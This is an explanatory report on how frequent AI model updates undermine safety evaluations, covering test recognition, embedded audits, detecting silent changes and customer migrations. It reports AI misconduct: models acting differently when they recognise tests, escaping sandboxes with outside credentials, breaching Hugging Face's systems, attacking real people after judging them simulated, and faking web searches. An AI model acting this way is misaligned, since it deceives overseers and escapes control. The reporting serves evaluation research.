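Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily a model can recognise the usual tests. At OpenAI, they gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the kind of test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

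A hypothetical model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test runs, it will take only 100 of 10,000 to be real, and the evaluator should expect one failure. In 10,000 real conversations, it would mistake 538 for tests and misbehave in about 95 of the others.

However, GPT-5.2 was answering a direct question, and a model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues also checked how often GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning, without prompting, that it was in an alignment test (a test for behaviour the model's developers don't intend). It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of such tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

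A model that suspects it is being tested may still not change its behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulation. In hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning mentioned a test and 39% of the runs where it did not. But the runs may have differed in other ways, and the researchers found no systematic influence of these mentions on outcomes. In one run, the model noted that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, then poured the liquid as instructed.

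Developers can check whether a model recognises tests by comparing how often it says it suspects one during testing and in ordinary use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam voiced this suspicion about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in real use. The exception was the jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Developers can easily repeat this check after every update, but it finds only suspicions that the model puts into words.

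### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic tests whether its models stay within bounds by weakening a sandbox and counting how often a model uses credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in output from Mythos 5.2 than from other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

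The fall is good evidence that the newer model breaks out of this sandbox far less often. Even with only 50 scenarios per model, chance would almost never produce such a large difference. It is harder to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

In a bad case, Mythos 5.2 would behave perfectly whenever it recognised a test and exactly like Mythos 5 whenever it didn't. If it recognised a share w of the scenarios, then

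measured rate = (1 − w) × 39%

For recognition alone to lower the measured rate to 3.1%, the model would have to have recognised 92% of the scenarios as tests. If recognition was much less common, most of the fall must have another cause, such as better training. For example, if the model recognised 43% of the scenarios, the rate in the 57% it took to be real could be at most 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or 5.4%.

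The 43% comes from a different set of Anthropic's tests, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and another model judged whether treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox with less test recognition, which counts somewhat against the bad case. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests in which a version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is much weaker than acting on it, but because recognition could be that common, the sandbox result alone can't exclude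 the bad case.

A model can also behave worse when it wrongly believes it is in a test, because it may do things it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they relied on. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. So the 3.1% could be higher or lower than the rate in real use, and cheema found little or no estimate from Anthropic of the effect's size or direction.

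XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the developer, Anthropic, and the government testers at AISI disagreed in October about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Giving the same model the same tasks in more and less realistic settings could help settle this.

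Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model may have recognised the test.

### Testing with real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose making tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations that users had with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading program then counts the bad replies. In these tests, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations, far closer than in the usual tests.

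The method gives a forecast that the developer can check after release. Across several GPT-5 models, when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the forecast was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts.

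Some forecasts were badly wrong. One fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted. For that model, the method did no better overall than assuming that each fault would be as common as in the previous model, partly because many rates had hardly changed. This stability is evidence that old results can still be useful for a new version, at least for common kinds of misbehaviour in chat.

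A developer can automate most of this and repeat it for each update, but like any sample, it will usually miss very rare failures. Agents are harder to test this way because someone has to simulate the files and websites they use. Outsiders don't have the private conversations, but they can use a public collection called WildChat. Forecasts based on WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

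### Testing earlier and from the inside

Other evaluators want to start testing before a model is finished. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented this breach, which happened well before any release.

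Testing during training gives evaluators more time and can prevent harm inside the company. But the developer will keep changing the model after those tests, so someone still has to repeat the important ones on the final version. Early testing makes that easier, mainly by letting evaluators fix their test harness and learn how the model tends to behave beforehand.

Charnock and colleagues favour embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with access similar to employees'. In the first, one person from METR spent three weeks in March 2026 testing how well Anthropic monitored its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI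 agents, which were often unreliable.

OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying models in training, in evaluations and in use by OpenAI's staff, and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

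Transluce's review could stay useful through many updates, because if it finds that one of OpenAI's tests misses deception, the finding applies to every model that OpenAI checks with that test. A finding about one model's behaviour is likely to go out of date sooner. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, so that evaluators can follow changes as they happen. This would suit frequent updates better than any fixed visit, but it would take more of the developer's time, expose more of its secrets, and require evaluators to have enough staff to keep up.

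### Assurance levels and safety cases

An outsider reading an evaluator's report also needs to know how much the evaluator took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. It matches the best current practice. AAL-2 requires more confidential information and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper proposes it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors would verify the company's claims continuously and could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

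A higher assurance level makes an audit more trustworthy but doesn't by itself keep the findings valid for longer. An AAL-2 audit could establish exactly how a model behaved in March and still provide little information about its replacement in April. Brundage and colleagues accept that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as company governance, look again after major releases or incidents, and use automatic monitoring for the rest. The expiry rule could work with today's audits, as long as auditors learn of the changes.

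A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for documents of this kind before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

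A safety case suits a changing system because it links each conclusion to its evidence, so engineers can see which parts an update affects. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model would undermine the developer's control: training did not reward such behaviour, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it in use inside the company, and monitors would notice any reasoning about it. A faster server probably affects none of these claims. Further training requires new evidence for all four, and the new version has no record of internal use to support the third.

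Developers may be tempted to reuse evidence from earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden faults are unlikely in current ones. In September, Anthropic relied on that report when it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from Opus 5.5 as low. This is reasonable if successive models are alike, but the report's stated limitations include the possibility that abilities or behaviour change suddenly and that models recognise tests more than Anthropic believes.

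In November 2026, OpenAI added staged reviews, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review deals with harm inside the company, which testing just before launch would miss. Whether the reviews cover frequent updates depends on what OpenAI counts as a new model. The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 was an update to a model released nearly a year earlier, so a review required only before a model's first release would not have covered it.

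## Whether outsiders can tell that a system has changed

If an audit finding lapses when the system changes, somebody has to notice the change. Sometimes the supplier announces it, as DeepSeek did with each new model behind deepseek-chat. Otherwise outsiders have to infer the change from the system's answers.

### Comparing new answers with stored ones

An unchanged model may word its answer to the same question differently each time, so a customer can't tell from two answers a month apart whether the model has changed. The customer has to ask the question many times on each occasion and compare how often each answer comes up.

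Suppose the bank asks its model 50 times on the day of its evaluation to choose between red and blue, and gets "red" 40 times. A month later it asks another 50 times and gets "red" 25 times. A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the gap. A program shuffles all 100 answers together, splits them into two groups of 50 and counts the reds in each, then repeats this thousands of times. Fewer than one shuffle in 200 produces a gap of 15 or more, so the bank can be fairly confident that something has changed.

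Unlike an accuracy test, this one needs no correct answers or grader, so the prompts can be trivial. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five simple multiple-choice prompts to check relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. The study compared 16 current models, asking each question 50 times. For the four models examined most closely, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the check was right more than 99.5% of the time about whether a relay was serving the model it claimed. Each check cost less than five cents.

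### Log-probability tracking

A tester can learn more from each request if the API also returns the model's probabilities. Some APIs do this for the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens, and give the probabilities as logarithms. In December 2025 Chauvin and colleagues published a test that uses these numbers:

1. Send the model a prompt consisting of the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. Do this several times.
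2. Average each token's log probability over the requests. If a token is missing from one of the lists, use the lowest value in that list, since the missing value can't be higher.
3. Repeat both steps later.
4. For each token, take the difference between the two averages and ignore its sign. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.

With n tokens, and averages aᵢ in the first round and bᵢ in the second,

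S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) ÷ n

If three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 at first and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 later, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and S, their mean, is 0.2. Log probabilities vary a little even when nobody has changed the model, so the tester uses a permutation test to see how often chance alone would produce an S that large.

Further training usually shifts the probabilities for unrelated prompts too, and these side effects make updates hard to evaluate but easier to detect. This is why the letter "x" works as a test prompt even though it has nothing to do with customer complaints.

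To compare their test with others, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. They measured each test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
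|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single training step on a single example. The algebra questions may be just as accurate, since testing only five models left wide margins of error, but they cost more than 2,000 times as much at GPT-4.1's prices. All three methods struggled to detect training with adapters, which changes the weights far less but can still produce emergent misalignment.

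Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one company. They compared each 24 hours of answers with the 24 hours before. Testing every hour at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint, so they reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

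The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year. None was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37. This surprised the researchers because users might expect these models to be more stable. However, at least four-fifths of the endpoints served open-weight models.

The true number could be higher. If a company moved its users to a new version over several weeks, each day would look much like the one before, and the rule might miss the change. The researchers also had trouble confirming what they found. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

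Most endpoints can't be tested this way. Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts.

### Tests that need only text

In April 2025, Dima and colleagues proposed a test that compares features of ordinary text. They asked models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as length, emotional tone, and how predictable the text was to another language model. For each feature, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value at which the old and new texts differ most. For example, if 60% of the old reviews but only 45% of the new ones are under 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 15 percentage points.

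The method could tell five older OpenAI models apart, but it needed thousands of texts from each. When Dima and colleagues applied the predictability measure to sets of 22,000 texts, they could not detect a new model that had written 1% of the texts, but they could detect an increase in its share from 1% to 5%. A gradual release could therefore go unnoticed at first.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test that compares two sets of whole answers. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token or character. If answers within a set match each other more closely than they match the other set, the two sets probably come from different systems. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark 77.4% of the time. It did worse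 in Chauvin and colleagues' comparison, where many of the changes were tiny.

If a model's weights are public, a tester can run the original and compare its answers with a host's. Gao and colleagues did this in the summer of 2024 for 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave measurably different answers from the published weights. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the original Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but the team shared no results with any host before publication.

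*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a host may deliberately substitute a smaller or compressed version of a model to cut costs and answer faster.

In February 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a much cheaper method that also needs only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose "cat" and "dog" each have a probability of about 40%. At temperature zero, the software picks the more likely token, so tiny variations between runs can change the answer from one to the other. If an update moves the probabilities to 41% and 39%, the answer becomes "cat" every time.

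To find border inputs, the tester sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that get more than one answer. The tester records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and later needs only three more answers to each to check for a change. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices and detected changes with an AUC of 0.9. The closest competing method that used only text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

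Chauvin and colleagues used the method on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, on 29 January, when the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who missed the announcement could have detected the switch from a few one-word answers.

These were mostly inexpensive models, though, and the method can fail when an API hides the model's reasoning, because the tester then can't see the first token. How well it works on the most capable commercial systems is not yet known.

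### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm doesn't show the customer what changed. Miao and colleagues note that their test alone can't distinguish a different model from a change in search, tools or other software around the model. In their experiments, even minor changes to the settings could trigger an alarm for some models.

Finding the cause of a change usually requires the supplier's help. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence of change. In December 2025 it reported a change in the model Kimi K2 at the host Parasail. Parasail's staff confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had moved the model to another company's hardware. The previous month, the monitor had found no changes in Kimi K2 on the servers of its developer,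 Moonshot, but had raised an alarm on nearly every check at another host, DeepInfra.

Detecting a change also doesn't show whether it matters. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two sets of answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy on a programming test. Some pairs were far apart but equally bad, because they failed in different ways. In one change from the 189-endpoint study, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens to text.

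The more sensitive a test is, the more harmless changes it will report. I think these methods are most useful for deciding when to run a proper evaluation. The bank could check for changes every night and rerun its 1,600 complaints only when a check finds one.

OpenAI used to provide a more direct signal, a code called system_fingerprint that came with each answer and identified the server configuration that produced it. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request thousands of times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even though four of the six were dated snapshots. No code came with more than 18.8% of the answers from any name. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

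Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even a dated name does not identify a fixed configuration. That seems right, but the configuration probably changes much more often than the behaviour. They recorded 129 codes for the GPT-4o snapshot of August 2024, but Chauvin and colleagues had found no change in the same snapshot between June and December 2025. The two studies covered different periods, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a customer who ran a full evaluation whenever the code changed would have done much unnecessary work.

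The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the system has not changed. In the first weeks of Anthropic's August 2025 routing error, a monitor sending one request an hour would have reached the wrong servers only about once every five days.

A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test prompts and use the old version to answer only those. A lone "x" arriving every hour would be easy to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using some public prompts, so that anyone can repeat the check, and some secret ones that testers replace regularly. If only the secret prompts show a change, the supplier may have adjusted the system to pass the public ones. Chauvin and colleagues think that being caught doing this would damage a supplier's reputation more than the undisclosed update would have.

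### The Silent Updates Scorecard

All these tests need a baseline, such as answers the customer saved earlier or a trusted copy of the model. A customer relying on the supplier's own safety tests has no saved answers from the version the supplier tested, so it needs a chain of custody, which is a checkable link between that version and the one being served.

Abraham and Bucknall looked for such links in their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026. They assessed nine suppliers that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement dates and safety evaluations. A supplier can score up to 37 points, or slightly fewer if it has no chatbot. They also scored seven hosts on a separate set of four questions.

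One author did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. The other author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the suppliers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The researchers searched for counterexamples on questions where every supplier scored zero. A low score means outsiders couldn't find the information, which may still exist inside the company. Meta came last with 8 points, but its API was behind a waiting list for part of the study.

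On average, the suppliers earned 44% of the available points. OpenAI had the most, with 23, while Cohere had the highest percentage, at 62.9%, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The results on safety evaluations are more informative than the totals:

| What the supplier provides | Suppliers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in its API | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
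| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| The exact identifier of the evaluated snapshot | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match an API response to the evaluated version | 0 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify the dated snapshot that produced them. An auditor who queries a dated snapshot through the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, therefore can't tell whether the scores describe it. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so the auditor also can't tell which policy applied to the evaluated version.

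OpenAI could have fixed the first problem with one sentence in the system card. Anthropic comes closest to doing this. It states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released snapshot, and the model's name refers to a fixed version. But some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

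Abraham and Bucknall still count Anthropic among the nine that offer no way to match a response to the evaluated version, because customers have to trust the company about which model answered. This is a demanding standard. A bank that trusts its supplier can already match Opus 4.7 to its system card, which may be enough for most everyday uses, but a regulator investigating whether the supplier has told the truth needs independent proof.

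### Contracts that forbid testing

Even when a test is technically possible, the supplier's terms of service may prohibit it. Cohere (2022) barred customers in its terms of use from accessing its service for "monitoring availability, performance or functionality" or for any other benchmarking. Cohere (2025) included the same ban in an API agreement. Read literally, this ban would stop customers from checking whether an update had made their own products worse. In terms dated July 2026, Cohere (2026) still prohibited benchmarking and competitive analysis.

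Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine suppliers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, prohibit using their services to develop competing products, which the researchers think could extend to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and news reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. A bank testing complaint replies is not developing a competing product, but an independent research group is harder to classify, especially if it also trains models.

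Some hosts also restrict testing. Together AI scores well on disclosure, but its terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors and academics. They suggest requiring testers to publish their methods, notify the supplier and have no commercial purpose. The last condition would exclude a bank checking its own product, so customers would still need permission in their contracts.

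### Hashes and signed answers

Software engineers can identify an exact version of a file by its hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash. Git, which programmers use to track code, identifies each saved version by its hash.

The host Replicate does the same for models. Each deployment has a version identifier calculated from its contents, and older versions remain available through the API. An evaluator can publish the identifier with the test results, and a customer can request that exact version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their study.

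A hash can show that two versions are identical, but not that either one is the developer's original. In 2024, one of Replicate's endpoints was among 11 whose answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. Customers also can't inspect Replicate's servers, so they still have to trust the company to run the version it names.

Secure hardware could reduce that dependence. Ristea and Mavroudis describe servers that record the weights and settings at startup, then sign every answer with a key linked to that record. A customer could check the signature without seeing the weights. The supplier would have to agree to install suitable equipment, and customers would have to trust the supplier to set it up honestly. If the record covered every server setting, it might change as often as OpenAI's codes did, and customers would again have to work out which changes mattered.

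Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer would require less trust, but they are slow to generate. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, far too long for a chatbot.

### What suppliers have reason to withhold

Suppliers have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. Log probabilities can help customers detect changes, but researchers have also used them to recover hidden prompts and work out parts of a commercial model's internal design, so providing them through an API can help competitors copy the product. A full description of a new safety filter would help attackers look for ways around it.

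Disclosure also takes work and gives auditors more to question. Abraham and Bucknall expect suppliers to resist rules that would limit their freedom to make unannounced updates. Some of that freedom is useful, since a supplier that had to document every server repair might delay repairs.

These are better reasons for withholding the details of a change than for hiding that it happened. Together AI already discloses its numerical precision, and Replicate's identifiers reveal nothing about how a model works. OpenAI would have given away very little by stating which dated snapshot its GPT-5 system card describes.

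## What customers do when the model under their product changes

Suppliers announce when they are retiring a model, so a customer doesn't need a statistical test to find out. Suppose the bank drafted its complaint replies with the snapshot claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, through Anthropic's own API. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave notice that it would retire this snapshot on 30 November. That gave the bank 61 days to move its product to another model before requests for the snapshot began to fail.

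### Notice

According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Every notice since December 2025 has given 60 to 62 days, although some earlier ones gave about six months.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a standard model and three months for specialised variants, but warns that previews may get as little as two weeks. It makes exceptions for safety or compliance problems. GPT-5 got six months' notice, while several snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, got three. OpenAI lists the dates without explaining the difference. Customers have complained on OpenAI's developer forum about the missing notice.

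The end date also depends on where the customer gets the model. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, had at least five in 2026. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives one, and AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives those for Bedrock, the hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS):

| Where the customer used Claude 3 Haiku | Notice period began | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 19 February | 20 April |
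| Google Cloud | 23 February | 23 August |
| Bedrock, most regions | 10 March | 10 September |
| Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo | 10–13 October | 13 November |
| Bedrock in Canada | 15 October | 27 November |

A Canadian Bedrock customer could keep the model seven months longer than an Anthropic customer. The regions with the latest end dates had the shortest formal notice, though. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* sets a minimum notice of six months, but its table shows only four to six weeks for these regions. Customers there could at least see from March that the model was ending elsewhere.

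After a retirement notice, the customer has to find every program that uses the old model. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and access key, which should turn up even a forgotten report that runs once a month. The export won't show products that the customer bought from other companies. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of the office automation tool that any automation still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail once those models were retired in June 2026.

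Even a careful reader can misunderstand a shutdown notice. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether the shutdown of gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 also covered the alias gpt-5-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed only the dated name in August 2026, but it included both names by November.

### Choosing a replacement

Anthropic recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Sonnet 4.5 and will retire it no earlier than 28 September 2027. The bank might have preferred Sonnet 4.6, hoping that the next version up would behave more like the old one. But Anthropic promises to keep Sonnet 4.6 only until 17 February 2027, eleven weeks after the bank's deadline, so the bank could have ended up doing the whole job twice within a year.

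The recommended replacement can also change while a customer is testing it. In August OpenAI advised GPT-5 customers to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, since OpenAI had not scheduled its shutdown, but would be starting on an older model.

### Retesting and rewriting

The bank then runs the same past complaints through both models and counts the negative flips. It has to do this before the old model's retirement date, and it should save that model's answers, because nobody can generate more of them afterward. OpenAI advises its customers to compare speed and cost as well.

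OpenAI customers who used GPT-5 and stored their prompts and tests with the company had to move all three at about the same time. OpenAI made Evals, its tool for storing and running evaluations, read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled it to close on 30 November. It planned to withdraw customers' stored prompts the same day, and GPT-5 was due to shut down on 11 December.

Plain incompatibilities usually show up the first time the software runs on the new model. The bank's software sets the temperature to zero, but Claude models since version 4.7 return an error for any temperature other than the default. A programmer can fix that in minutes, though the bank loses a setting that made its replies more consistent.

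Changes in behaviour take longer to fix. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of Box, which sells software for storing and managing company documents, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". Kus said executives often expect a newer model to give better results, and are often wrong. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), he adds that the harness now affects results more than the choice among the best models. Box therefore tests models and harnesses together. The bank should do the same, because a prompt full of warnings about Sonnet 4.5's recurring mistakes may make Sonnet 5.5 perform worse.

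Fine-tuning adds more work, because training done on one model does not transfer to the next. PayPal tried it in internal testing of an agent that helps shoppers find and buy products, before the agent reached customers. It moved to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it, which improved accuracy, but not enough. PayPal has since decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model. OpenAI's customers may be unable to repeat it. Their fine-tuned models shut down with the base models they were built on, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers can't start new training jobs on its self-service platform.

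After rewriting the prompt, the bank needs to test it on complaints its engineers have not yet used. The engineers will have adjusted the prompt until it handled the old complaints correctly, so a good score on those no longer shows much about how it will handle new ones.

### Copied traffic and a gradual switch

Old complaints don't include what customers are writing about this month, so the bank can send a copy of each live complaint to the new model while staff keep using the old model's drafts. Engineers call this shadow testing. At 1,000 complaints a week, two weeks would produce 2,000 pairs of drafts. The test could reveal a new kind of dispute, a filter that blocks quoted threats, or slow replies at busy times.

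The bank has to disconnect the new model from any tool that acts on the outside world, or the copied request might trigger a second refund. It also has to pay for two models at once. Shadow testing works poorly for conversations, because the customer's next message responds to the old model's reply, not the new one's.

Only a real switch shows how people react to the new drafts. The bank might first use the new model for 5% of complaints, chosen at random, and watch how much staff rewrite the drafts and how many customers complain again. If that 5% amounts to 50 complaints a week, the bank has a 39% chance each week of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 1 draft in 100. Using the model for 25% of complaints raises the chance to 92%, but more customers may receive a bad reply. Some customers of Tetrate, a company that routes requests among models, limit the risk by trying automatic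 routing with one team first. They extend it only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

### Going back, while the old model lasts

If the new model does badly, the bank can return to the old one, which is called rollback. This can take minutes if the bank has kept the old prompt and harness together with the old model's identifier. Rollback doesn't recall letters already sent, but it stops the new model from producing more.

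Customers can roll back only until the supplier withdraws the old model. If the bank spends five weeks on rewriting and two on testing with copied traffic, it has 12 of its 61 days left for the gradual switch. If a fault then appears in January, when annual statements go out, the old model would no longer be available. The bank would have to repair the product while customers were using it, or send staff back to writing replies by hand.

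Another host may offer more time. AWS plans to keep Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock until 8 April 2027. But it closed the model to new customers on 8 October 2026, so the bank would have had only eight days after Anthropic's notice to set up access. Existing customers may also lose access to a retiring model if they don't use it for 15 days. A Bedrock customer that moves everything to the new model could lose the ability to switch back long before the end date, unless it keeps sending the old model some requests.

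A customer can sometimes pay to keep using a model past its shutdown date. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* allows for private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer. Most customers will do better to keep a second current model tested and ready to switch to.

### How often it goes well

In October 2026 VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. As Marshall reports, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Among those respondents:

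- 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, including 36% who said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.
- 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% said either that performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company went back to the original model.

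At least a quarter of these respondents must have needed weeks of work even though the new model turned out fine, since 70% and 55% add up to 125%. The 45% aren't all failures, because a company that reworked its application may have ended up with a better product, and one that went back to the old model may have lost little besides the engineers' time.

The October sample was probably small. In the August survey of the same series, 162 companies named a main platform (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). If about 160 people answered in October, about 75 of them had changed a model, and with sampling error alone, the true share who had trouble could be anywhere from about 34% to 56%. VentureBeat also describes its samples as self-selected in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, which draws on the June surveys. People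 who have just struggled with a new model may be more willing to answer questions about it.

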